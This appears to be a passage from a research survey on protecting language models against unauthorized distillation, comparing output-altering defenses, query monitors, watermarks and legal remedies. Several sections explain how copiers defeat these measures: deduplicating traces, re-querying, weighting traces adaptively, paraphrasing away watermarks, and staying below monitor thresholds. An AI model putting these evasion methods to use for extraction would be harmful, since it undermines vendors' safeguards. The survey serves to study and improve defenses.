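In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) leave the teacher unchanged and have a second model rewrite each trace before the customer sees it. An automated search tries many versions of the rewriting instructions and scores each by how much it lowers the accuracy of proxy students trained on the rewritten traces.

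This method produced the strongest result of any described here. The best instructions cut a student's accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and the harder MATH test. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and about 22% on MATH, because the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

That improvement also points to a weakness in the test, because the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, has about 17 times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter teacher whose traces it rewrote. A vendor with a frontier model has no model 17 times larger. It could have the frontier model rewrite its own traces, but Ma and colleagues did not test a teacher and rewriter of equal ability. The rewriting would also add to the cost of every answer.

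### Blending the teacher with a weaker model

*The Distillation Game* proposes a cheaper method called Product-of-Experts. It multiplies the teacher's probabilities by those of a proxy student:

$$\pi_{\text{released}}(v) \propto \pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)^{1-\gamma}\; \pi_{\text{proxy}}(v)^{\gamma}$$

The setting $\gamma$ runs from 0, which gives the teacher alone, to 1, which gives the proxy alone. The method suppresses tokens that the teacher rates much higher than the proxy does, on the theory that these tokens reflect abilities the student lacks. In the claims example, suppose the proxy gives "approve", "refer" and "reject" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. With $\gamma = 0.65$, the released model writes "refer" 16% of the time instead of 30%. Both the copier and the paying insurer therefore get less of the teacher's skill at spotting claims that need a second look.

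### Sharing randomness between accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves each customer's answers statistically unchanged. A language model's output depends on the prompt and on random numbers, which the vendor controls. The system sorts prompts into groups by meaning, counts how many prompts from each group an account has sent, and derives the random numbers from the group and the count. Within one account the numbers never repeat, so the answers look exactly like ordinary ones. Two accounts that each send their fifth question about the same subject get the same random numbers, and therefore similar answers.

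This makes extra accounts less useful. In the simplest version, where everyone makes the same request, a copier with 50 accounts collects 50 copies of one account's data. In the language-model tests, students trained on the linked data improved 56% to 81% as much as they did with ordinary data. On GSM8K, for example, a Llama student's score rose from 43.6% to 73.4% with ordinary data and to 62.7% with linked data. The set-up probably favored the defense, because the training prompts included ten phrasings of each question. A copier with more varied questions would get fewer near-duplicates.

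### Nine simple defenses compared

Jiang's DistillGuard tests simpler measures that a vendor could apply to finished text. A Qwen3-14B teacher answered 10,000 prompts (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general requests). DistillGuard then applied nine defense settings to the same answers and trained a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student on each resulting set. The copier was naive, asking each question once and using whatever came back.

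The table gives the strongest setting of each kind. Another model graded the chat answers out of 10. The last column is calculated from the percentage losses that Jiang reports for the teacher.

| Defense | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, chat | Teacher's own mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72% |
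| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 13% |

Removing the reasoning from outputs lowered the student model's mathematics score by more than 7%, the only one of the 27 combinations of defense and test to do so. Jiang concludes that rewording a correct answer doesn't make it less useful for training, and that any output useful to customers is also useful to copiers.

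The conclusion may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. As noted earlier, the student may have learned no mathematics even from the undefended teacher. If so, the defenses had no gain to remove and would have looked useless however good they were.

The one large effect is also suspect. Deleting the working from a finished answer should not change the answer, yet the teacher's own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The filter may have removed or garbled many of the answers. If so, the student trained on damaged data, and the result is poor evidence about hiding the reasoning while leaving the answers intact. The evidence that altered outputs harm honest users is more convincing. When 30% of prompts got wrong answers, the teacher's mathematics score fell by almost a quarter, while the student's fell by 2%.

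### What the test assumes about the copier

A copier who notices spoiled data can discard it, repair it or ask again. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a claim about a defense means little unless it specifies what the copier is able to do. They describe a copier by three things:

- The *query budget* $Q$ is the number of requests the copier can send.
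- The *data budget* $D$ is the number of different prompts it has.
- The *interface profile* $P$ covers what the service accepts, what it does to an answer before returning it, and what it returns besides text.

Work on the copier's own computers, such as cleaning data or training the student, is treated as unlimited because the vendor can't restrict it. Earlier tests nearly always set $Q$ equal to $D$, with one request per prompt. Libon and colleagues see no reason for this, since good prompts are hard to find and repeat requests are easy to make.

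In the original test of antidistillation sampling, the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20% and the student's by about 40%. A later study took the method as its example and kept the original models and 5,231 GSM8K questions. It examined five strength settings that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy.

Deleting repeated text from the collected traces recovered much of the performance the student had lost, without any extra requests. The student did better with the cleaned traces than with no distillation at all five settings, even though the raw traces at the higher settings had made it worse. When the copier could also send twice as many requests as it had questions, and so ask again where an answer was wrong, the student scored nearly as well at the three weakest settings as one trained on undefended traces.

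Some services let the user supply the opening words of the model's answer. With this feature, the student gained about five more points, and the defense failed at all five settings under the larger query budgets. A vendor can remove the feature, as Anthropic has done on its recent models.

### The matched-utility budget

Doubling the query budget may seem generous to the copier. Libon and colleagues answer this by deriving the budget from the defense itself. A defense that makes the teacher less accurate forces honest customers to ask some questions again. The copier receives the same answers through the same interface, so a realistic test should let it ask again as often as they do. The matched-utility budget is therefore

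$$Q = D \times \mathbb{E}[n],$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts an honest user needs to get a correct answer. If every attempt at a question succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number is $1/p$. A teacher that is right nine times in ten needs 1.1 attempts on average, and one that is right seven times in ten needs 1.4. Hard questions can need far more.

A stronger setting damages each trace more but also gives the copier a larger budget for replacing it. Under the matched budget, the student recovered almost completely at the higher strengths, where the defense had looked best. Libon and colleagues interpolated this recovery curve from their other results rather than running a separate experiment. They also left out questions that the teacher failed 16 times in a row, so the true budget would be larger than their estimate.

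The argument assumes that someone can tell a wrong answer from a right one. That is easy for school mathematics when a list of solutions is available. An insurer could check the model's decisions against past claims, but neither an honest customer nor a copier can easily tell whether a long letter is slightly worse than it should have been.

### Students that adapt

The copier can also keep every trace but give more weight to the useful ones. *The Distillation Game* tests this with a student that weights each trace before learning from it. The weight is proportional to $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ estimates how much training on the trace would improve the student on a small set of problems with known answers, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the weighting favors traces with high $v$. The student sends no extra requests. A trace that is mostly one repeated word gets almost no weight.

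| Test and defense | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

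On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's score by about 5 points and the passive student's by 23, but the adaptive student's by only about 5. Product-of-Experts lowers the teacher's score by about 6 points and the adaptive student's by 7. It runs faster than antidistillation sampling, and a grading model rated its reasoning easier to check. The grading model's scores agreed fairly well with a human's on a sample of 30 traces.

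A third kind of adaptation is further training. Javaheri and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning could make up for summarized reasoning, also tried it on students that had learned from antidistillation traces. They tested three strengths of antidistillation, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings were almost level with one trained on clean traces, and ahead of one that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, and it left the teacher barely working. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss would put most vendors off. Their students had only 0.5 billion parameters each, so the result needs repeating with larger models.

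Trace rewriting has resisted countermeasures better so far. Ma and colleagues tested two, paraphrasing the rewritten traces and giving more weight to the informative steps, and both produced worse students than using no countermeasure. But the tests covered only direct training on the traces, without later reinforcement learning. *The Distillation Game* also reports that rewriting can significantly reduce the quality of the traces, even when the answers stay correct.

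### Whether a higher cost is enough

A vendor can reply that a defense is useful even if it can be broken. If it forces the copier to send twice as many requests, build a set of checked problems and pay for reinforcement learning, some copiers will give up and others will finish too late to matter. On a hosted service, doubling the requests also doubles the bill and gives the vendor more chances to notice the copying. Both defenses in the table left the copy somewhat worse than it would have been without them, even against adaptive students.

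This is a fair argument, and the best one for output perturbation. It is strongest for methods that have no downside for honest users, such as linking the randomness between accounts. It is weaker for antidistillation sampling, because the vendor must accept slower generation on every customer's requests for as long as the service runs, while the copier pays for extra requests only once.

Vendors could limit the damage by altering only the answers they send to suspected copiers, as the American agencies' joint advisory recommends. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a system that gives the teacher's reasoning a disruptive writing style when it detects a suspicious request and otherwise leaves the text alone. Honest users then get altered answers only when the system wrongly flags them. Libon and colleagues also cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool,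 as evidence that vendors already alter more than text. The service silently added made-up tools to the list given to the model.

### Altered outputs on a sealed server

A sealed server gives the copier most of the advantages that mattered in these tests. Under a flat licence, repeating a query costs little more than the electricity. The query budget can be many times the data budget, whereas the three weakest settings of antidistillation sampling failed when it was only twice as large. The customer's own records supply the prompts and a way to check many of the answers.

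Updates also reach a sealed server slowly, so its owner may have months to compare repeated answers from the same defense, work out what it does and test ways of cleaning the data. A hosted vendor can change the proxy or the strength setting at any time, and a copier may not notice until the student has trained on the new data.

Altered outputs would slow such a copier down. By two of the earlier estimates, collecting 800,000 long examples takes 6 or 45 days, depending on the model. If the copier needed twice as many requests, both figures would double. If the defense also made the server 2.9 times slower, as antidistillation sampling did on GSM8K, collection would take between five weeks and almost nine months. The slowdown would probably be smaller for a large model, since a small proxy adds proportionally less work. Most of this delay comes from the slower server, and a vendor could get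 that part by limiting the server's speed, without the risk of altered outputs putting stray words in a bank's records.

A token cap would work poorly alongside these defenses. If altered answers make honest customers ask again 40% more often, the vendor has to raise the cap by 40% so they can get the same amount of useful work done, and the copier gets the larger allowance too.

The vendor would need a detector inside the enclave to alter only suspected copiers' answers, but a long run of varied, difficult questions might come from a copier or from a hospital testing the model before using it. Without a reliable detector, altering outputs would degrade the answers every paying customer gets. Some buyers need the traces to explain their decisions, and traces containing false doubt or irrelevant words would no longer serve that purpose.

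Hiding such a defense would be difficult and risky. If customers can audit the enclave's program, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, they will find the proxy student and the code that uses it. The audit wouldn't reveal a defense trained into the weights, like the one Li and colleagues built, because customers can't inspect the weights. But if a bank later discovered that its supplier had secretly made the model's reasoning harder to follow, it would have good grounds to end the contract.

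Altered traces may not matter to an insurer that wants a narrow copy for claims letters, since the student can learn from the letters without the reasoning. The method in *DOGe* deliberately leaves final answers unchanged, and trace rewriting is also meant to preserve them. To spoil the training data, the vendor would have to change the letters, which are what the insurer is paying for. None of these experiments tested claims letters or similar writing.

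Linked randomness could still be useful for sealed models, though not against a single customer. Diao and colleagues designed it to counter a copier with many accounts, and one licence holder working alone would receive ordinary, independent answers. But if the vendor puts the same secret key in every enclave and treats each licence as one account, ten licence holders who pool their outputs on the same subject would find many near-duplicates. The method could work offline because the servers would not need to contact each other or the vendor. Restoring an old count would not help the customer, because the server would only repeat random numbers it had already used. Nobody has tested this arrangement, and it would do little if the ten companies divided the subjects among themselves.

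## Detecting copying during use and proving it afterwards

A vendor that can't prevent copying might still detect it, either while the customer is querying the model or once the copy exists. On a sealed server, monitoring the queries conflicts with the promise of privacy, and testing the copy requires access to a model the customer may never show to anyone.

### What gives bulk collection away

Heavy use is a weak sign of copying because the largest honest customers receive far more tokens than a copier needs. A single question is also weak evidence, since copiers take many of their questions from the same sources as everyone else. Detectors therefore analyze large groups of questions.

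The plainest sign is a repeated template. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, notes that Anthropic linked the accounts behind Alibaba's campaign because they all used one fixed prompt. A subtler sign is a change in the mix of subjects. To measure it, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, use a small language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then compare a new batch of questions, $X$, with a batch of past questions known to be honest, $Y$:

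$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{similarity within } X + \text{similarity within } Y - 2 \times \text{similarity between } X \text{ and } Y$$

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and each term is an average over pairs of questions. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.5 within the new batch, 0.3 within the old one and 0.25 between them, the result is 0.3. The vendor sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of honest traffic with each other, so it needs no examples of copying.

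Liu, Guo and Dong tested this on batches of 1,500 questions, using 14 pairings of copying and honest traffic. They also adapted several older detectors to the same test.

| Detector | False alarms | Caught when 5% of the batch is copying | Caught at 10% | Caught at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
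| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

These are good scores for such a simple method, but the test partly measures how easy it is to tell one dataset from another. The copying questions came from sources such as Wikipedia passages and medical quizzes, while much of the honest traffic came from other datasets, such as news and film reviews.

Khilar used more realistic traffic, about a million messages that real people had sent to a chatbot, and kept 17 later weeks for a single final test. Each week also included 50 simulated copying accounts that together sent about 1,640 questions, with no account busier than a typical user. The monitor searched for groups of accounts whose subjects had shifted in the same direction. Its three versions caught campaigns made of ready-made mathematics questions in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Detectors that judged accounts one at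 a time caught almost none in the earlier weeks, which Khilar had used for development.

However, the monitor can't distinguish copying from testing. When honest teams ran the questions from a school mathematics test from 3 or 10 accounts, they set off one version of the monitor in about 80% of the development weeks, as often as copiers did. A hospital testing a new model could also set it off. The copying accounts also made up at least 14% of the users in each week's final test. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable.

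The alarm also needs to go off early enough to limit the copying. A stricter version, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, typically took three weeks to go off. By then the copier had asked about 4,900 questions, enough to raise a small student model's mathematics score by 12.7 points, compared with 15.9 points for 10,000 questions.

Khilar also states a limit on any detector that uses only the questions. Suppose honest groups that behave exactly like the copier appear in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and the vendor accepts false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks. Then no test can catch the copier with a probability above $\alpha/\pi$. If $\alpha$ is 1% and $\pi$ is 10%, the probability of catching the copier is at most 10%.

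An insurer that copies a sealed model by saving the answers it gets about its daily claims asks the same questions as an honest insurer. In that case $\pi$ is 1, and even the best possible detector would flag the copier no more often than it would flag an honest customer. A customer collecting answers in chemistry, law and programming to make a general copy would be much easier to detect.

### A benchmark of ten defenses

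Researchers usually test each defense against one kind of copying that they choose themselves. In October, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defenses under the same conditions in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*. Three monitor the questions, three alter the answers to spoil training, three place a hidden mark in the answers, and one examines the finished model. The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the student was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, and each copier could ask 1,000 questions.

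The detectors' success depended almost entirely on where the questions came from. One copier used a fixed pool of questions, four-fifths of them from real chats. Another started with a few seed questions and expanded them with templates and follow-ups.

| Detector | Fixed-pool batches flagged | Template batches flagged | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
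| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 1 of 4 |

MMD caught every pure copying batch in its developers' own test but none of the batches from the fixed pool. The main reason is probably that the pool's questions were naturally worded, though the benchmark's batches also had only 50 questions, which gave the detector less data. The last column covers too few honest batches to show much. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest batches would still flag none of four about 6% of the time.

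The methods that alter answers had little effect on student accuracy here. Antidistillation sampling lowered the accuracy of the student trained on template questions by 3.5 percentage points, from 63.3% to 59.8%. Every other combination of method and copier changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

As in DistillGuard, though, the students may have learned little from the teacher in the first place. In a separate comparison of six ways of copying, with Llama models as teacher and student, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 60.7% with 100 answers and 60.5% with 10,000. Since a hundred times more data made almost no difference, most of the accuracy probably came from the base model. The method that trains a student against a discriminator averaged 55.8% with 1,000 questions in the same comparison, below the 61.1% from ordinary training, so its earlier success with GPT-5-Chat may not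 carry over to other models and tests.

### Monitoring that nobody reads

All of these detectors need the text of the questions, which a sealed server is meant to keep from the vendor. A vendor that wants some warning of copying has to rely on less information, and only the least informative option is in use today.

| What leaves the enclave | What it could reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens, request counts and lengths | Unusual volume | In use on Google's connected server |
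| Share of requests in each broad subject | Questions outside the customer's business | Proposal |
| One alarm from a detector inside the enclave | Traffic that resembles bulk collection | Proposal |
| Encrypted log that the customer stores | The full questions, if an auditor opens it | Proposal |

A detector inside the enclave would need little compute. Khilar's main calculation took about a fifth of a second on a single older GPU for each week of traffic, once a small model had computed the embeddings. Each weekly yes-or-no result would reveal at most one bit of information.

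Setting the threshold would be harder. These detectors learn what is normal from past honest traffic, and a new sealed server has none. If the customer starts copying on the first day, the copying becomes part of the baseline. Khilar found that copying during the weeks used for calibration sharply reduced every detector's power. The vendor could instead calibrate on traffic from its hosted service, but a hospital's questions differ from the general public's even when the hospital is not copying. A customer that can inspect the enclave's program would also know what the detector checks for.

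False alarms would also be a serious problem. Suppose a vendor has 200 customers, each with one sealed server, and two of them are copying. A detector that flags a copying customer in 90% of weeks and an honest one in 2% would produce about two correct alarms and four false ones a week. If the weeks are independent, an honest customer would have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. On a hosted service, an employee could read the flagged questions and dismiss most of the false alarms. The vendor of a sealed server could only ask the customer, who would probably say it had been testing the model.

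An encrypted log, like the one described for reasoning traces, could settle such a dispute. It would hold every question and answer, and the customer could open it only together with an independent auditor. Each entry would include a hash computed from that entry and the previous entry's hash. The vendor would receive only the latest hash each day, which reveals nothing about the text. If the customer later deleted or changed an entry, the remaining entries would no longer produce the hash the vendor holds. If the server is offline, a technician could collect the hashes during visits.

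The log would be easy to store because text takes up little space. But a bank or a hospital would be creating a complete record of its confidential work for a stranger to read one day, and some would refuse. The log would also contain only what the customer asked, so someone reading it could find 50,000 chemistry questions from an insurer but couldn't tell whether the insurer had trained a model on its own claims letters.

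### How a watermark reaches the student

A watermark lets the vendor look for evidence in the copy itself, without reading anyone's questions. In the most common kind, a secret key and the few preceding tokens determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list for each token the teacher writes. The program slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before choosing one. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can recompute the lists and find more green tokens than chance would produce.

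Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a student trained on such text picks up a faint preference for the same green tokens. The trace is too weak to find reliably in a page of the student's ordinary writing, because it appears only after the particular token sequences that the student saw in training. They therefore use a more focused test. With access to the student's weights, it works as follows:

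1. The vendor has the teacher write new watermarked text of the kind the copier probably collected.
2. It feeds this text to the suspected student and records which token the student predicts at each position.
3. It counts the green predictions, skipping any combination of tokens that it has already counted or that the student can see earlier in the text.
4. It works out how likely such a count would be for a model that never trained on the watermarked text.

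For an innocent model, each prediction is green with probability $\gamma$, the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The number of green predictions $S$ among $N$ then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and the p-value is

$$p = \Pr\left[S \ge s\right] = \sum_{i=s}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, \gamma^{i} (1-\gamma)^{N-i},$$

where $s$ is the observed count. A small p-value means that an innocent model would rarely produce so many green tokens.

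With $\gamma$ at 0.25, a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked outputs should make about 2,500 green predictions out of 10,000. A count of 2,600 has a p-value of about 1%, which is suspicious but not conclusive. The same 26% share in a million predictions has a p-value below $10^{-100}$. This is why Sander and colleagues score up to millions of tokens, far more than an ordinary watermark check needs.

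Their student trained on about 14 million tokens of instructions and answers. When only 5% of that text carried the watermark, the test still gave a p-value below $10^{-5}$. The evidence was far stronger when the vendor had kept the outputs it sold to the copier and could use them as the test text. The vendor of a sealed server has no such records, but it has the teacher and the key, so it can generate new text for the test.

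A watermark would also suit a sealed server because the enclave's program could apply it offline, and a customer who read the source code would learn that the watermark existed but not the key. The vendor could also give each licence its own key, so that a trace of the watermark in a copy would identify the server it came from. Nobody has tested this with a sealed model. The watermark would work best for long texts, because an answer limited to "approve" or "reject" leaves no room for choosing green words.

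### How repetition produces a false positive

The binomial formula holds only if the counted predictions are independent, and repeated text breaks that condition. Suppose a vendor skips the third step and scores 10,000 predictions from an insurer's model, but only 100 of them are distinct, and each occurs 100 times in stock phrases. By chance, 26 of the 100 are green.

The vendor counts 2,600 green predictions out of 10,000 and reports a p-value of about 1%, but it has only 100 independent observations. A model that wasn't trained on the vendor's outputs would produce 26 or more green tokens out of 100 about 45% of the time, so the result is no evidence of copying. Claims letters are full of stock phrases, so a vendor testing an insurer's model would have to be especially careful not to count repeated predictions as independent.

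A vendor can also accuse innocent companies by running a correct test often enough. Checking 500 unrelated models at a threshold of 1% would flag about five of them. Checking one model against 200 licence keys at the same threshold would produce about two false matches. The usual remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so a vendor with 200 keys would need a p-value below 0.00005 to keep the overall risk of a false match at 1%.

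### A mark made for students

An ordinary watermark favors every green token equally, including words that fit badly. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapt antidistillation sampling to choose the tokens that will teach a student the most about the green list. As before, a small proxy model stands in for the unknown student. The change to the score of token $t$ is proportional to

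$$\Delta_t = q_t\left(\mathbb{1}[t \in G] - L\right), \qquad L = \sum_{i \in G} q_i,$$

where $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for the token, $G$ is the green list, and $\mathbb{1}[t \in G]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. In the claims example, suppose "approve" and "refer" are green, so that $L$ is 0.6.

| Token | List | Proxy's probability | Ordinary watermark | Antidistillation fingerprint |
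|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | Green | 0.5 | +1 | +0.20 |
| refer | Green | 0.1 | +1 | +0.04 |
| reject | Red | 0.4 | 0 | −0.24 |

The vendor multiplies the last two columns by a strength setting. The fingerprint mostly affects tokens to which the proxy already assigns high probability, so it damages the text less for the same amount of evidence.

To test a suspected copy, Xu and colleagues measure the average share $g$ of green tokens over $n$ different contexts and use a cautious bound on the p-value, $p \le e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of the vocabulary that is green. If half the vocabulary is green, a share of 51% gives a bound of 0.14 over 10,000 contexts and about two in a billion over 100,000.

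The hardest version of the test used school mathematics. The vendor could see only the student model's text, did not know its training data, and used a proxy from a different model family. At a threshold that flagged none of the 100 student models that had not trained on marked answers, the fingerprint identified 55 of the 100 that had. An ordinary watermark identified 24. Because only 100 models without that training were tested, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 3%.

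The teacher solved only 67% of the problems at this strength, compared with about 80% at a gentler setting. Xu and colleagues expect a vendor to mark only the answers it sends to suspected copiers, but on a sealed server it would have to mark every answer. A hospital is unlikely to accept losing about 13 points of accuracy to help its supplier gather evidence.

Mixing in other data also weakens the fingerprint. Xu and colleagues trained students on blends of marked and unmarked answers, using a setting so strong that the teacher's accuracy was only 52%. The evidence weakened as the share of marked answers fell, and at small shares neither the fingerprint nor the ordinary watermark was much use. Sander and colleagues succeeded with 5% marked data, but they had far more text and access to the student's weights.

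Even a weak mark might give a vendor enough evidence if the copy was trained on many marked answers. The student models in the mathematics test learned from 7,473 marked answers, while a customer copying a sealed model broadly might collect 800,000. The most important open question about this method is whether a mark too weak to bother honest customers would be detectable after that much training.

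### What paraphrasing removes

A copier can rewrite the teacher's answers before training on them, which changes the token sequences that carry the mark. In the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, a second model paraphrased the marked answers, or translated them into another language and back, and a new student trained on the result.

| What the student trained on | p-value | Student's accuracy | Similarity to the teacher's answers |
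|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked answers | 0.90 | 58.3% | 0.37 |
| Marked answers | 0.31 | 58.1% | 0.38 |
| Marked answers, paraphrased | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.17 |
| Marked answers, translated and back | 0.80 | 48.6% | 0.09 |

The watermark that Sander and colleagues studied gave a p-value of 0.31 before rewriting, which is not evidence of copying. Rewriting moved the p-value closer to that of a model not trained on the outputs, but there was hardly any signal to remove. The fingerprint by Xu and colleagues left no trace in this student, even before rewriting.

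The failure of both marks doesn't contradict the earlier successes, because the students trained on only 1,000 answers and the watermark was weaker than the one Sander and colleagues had used. But the results suggest that a copier who takes only a small, well-chosen set of answers may leave no detectable mark.

Rewriting the teacher's outputs also makes the copy worse. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by two points and translation by more than nine, and both made the student's answers much less like the teacher's. A better rewriting model would probably do less harm. For an insurer, small changes of wording in a claims letter matter little if the decision stays the same, so paraphrasing may be a practical way to weaken a mark.

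### Accusing the wrong company

In the benchmark's most troubling result, Liu, Zhao and colleagues got a p-value of 0.000000026 when they tested for the watermark in a student model trained only on unmarked answers. If the test were sound, such a model would get a p-value this low about once in 38 million tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and some assumption behind the test must have failed, possibly because the test counted repeated text.

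A vendor can guard against this by running the same test on models it knows were not trained on its outputs, and repeating it on the suspected copy with many random keys. If the vendor's real key gives a result no more extreme than the random ones, the evidence is worthless, regardless of the value the formula gives.

Comparing the behavior of two models is even less reliable. One method in the benchmark gives the teacher and the suspected model the same 508 multiple-choice questions and counts how often their answers agree. The benchmark tested this method on three copies and four models that had never trained on the teacher's answers. The copy agreed with the teacher more often than the other model did in only 2 of the 12 possible pairings. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the highest agreement, 70.5%. It comes from the same developer as the teacher but is not a copy of it, so a vendor relying on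 this test would have accused the wrong model.

Even a genuine trace doesn't show who did the copying. Sander and colleagues point out that a developer can train on a chatbot's text by accident, for example when hired annotators use the chatbot for their work. An insurer sends its letters to thousands of policyholders, and some of that text may end up in another company's training data. Liu, Zhao and colleagues also cite research on watermark forgery, in which one party imitates another's watermark. A licence key found in a copy would therefore be a good reason to investigate a customer, but the vendor would need other evidence to prove that the customer had trained the model.

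### Getting access to the copy

All of these tests require access to the suspected model. The vendor can run the strongest versions of the tests if the model's owner publishes the weights. If the owner only sells access, the vendor can buy it and test the model's text, but those tests are less powerful. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, so American vendors can examine those models for as long as they like.

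An insurer has no reason to publish its copy and can run it on its own servers, where the vendor of the sealed model can neither download nor query it. The vendor might obtain some of the finished letters, but the trace is weakest in ordinary output, and the letters could just as well have come from the sealed model while the licence was valid.

The vendor could ask for a right of inspection in the contract. After the licence ended, an independent tester could run a fixed set of prompts on whatever models the customer uses for the same work and report only the result, so the customer would not have to show its data to the vendor. But the tester would have to trust the customer to present the right model, and a customer that had copied the sealed model in breach of contract might present a different one. In practice, the vendor would probably learn of a private copy from a former employee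 or from documents disclosed in a lawsuit.

### What proof would allow

A vendor with good evidence would most likely sue for breach of contract. It has a signed agreement with a known company, and if the agreement forbids training other models on the outputs, the vendor needs to show only that the customer did so. It could ask for damages and for a court order requiring the customer to stop using the copy or delete it. The amount of damages is uncertain because the vendor would have to show what the copy had cost it.

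Other laws are less suited to these cases. According to *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, the main American law against computer fraud is hard to enforce against people overseas, and the link between a model's outputs and a competitor's abilities is hard to prove in a trade-secret case. A customer with a sealed server is easier to reach, but it had permission to use the model, which would weaken a claim of unauthorized access. Sander and colleagues note that it is also an open question whether a model trained on another's outputs counts as a derivative work.

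American policy in 2026 has focused on foreign copiers, and most of it is still at the proposal stage. The White House has adopted a memorandum, NSTM-4, that treats foreign distillation as a national security threat. According to 何 (2026) in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, the memorandum describes existing computer-fraud and trade-secret law as inadequate against large-scale copying. It gives vendors no new right to sue.

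The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would use sanctions and export controls against foreign copiers. 虎嗅网 reported on July 10 that the House of Representatives had passed it, but 何's report of July 29 mentions only approval by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. It was not yet law on November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the federal government to pass it.

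A second bill, the bipartisan AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). The bill covers attackers from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

The government could also act without Congress by adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had not listed any of them over distillation as of mid-October. Hansen was still calling for it to do so a month later.

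Critics of the Model Theft Act object that it relies too heavily on breaches of a vendor's terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at will. According to 何, they propose that the law apply only when deliberate account fraud is combined with systematic extraction. That would protect researchers and ordinary developers from sanctions over a technicality. It would also not cover the customer of a sealed model, which signed up under its own name and paid for every answer. Neither version of the bill would change much for an American insurer that copies a sealed model for its own use, and the vendor would still depend on its contract.
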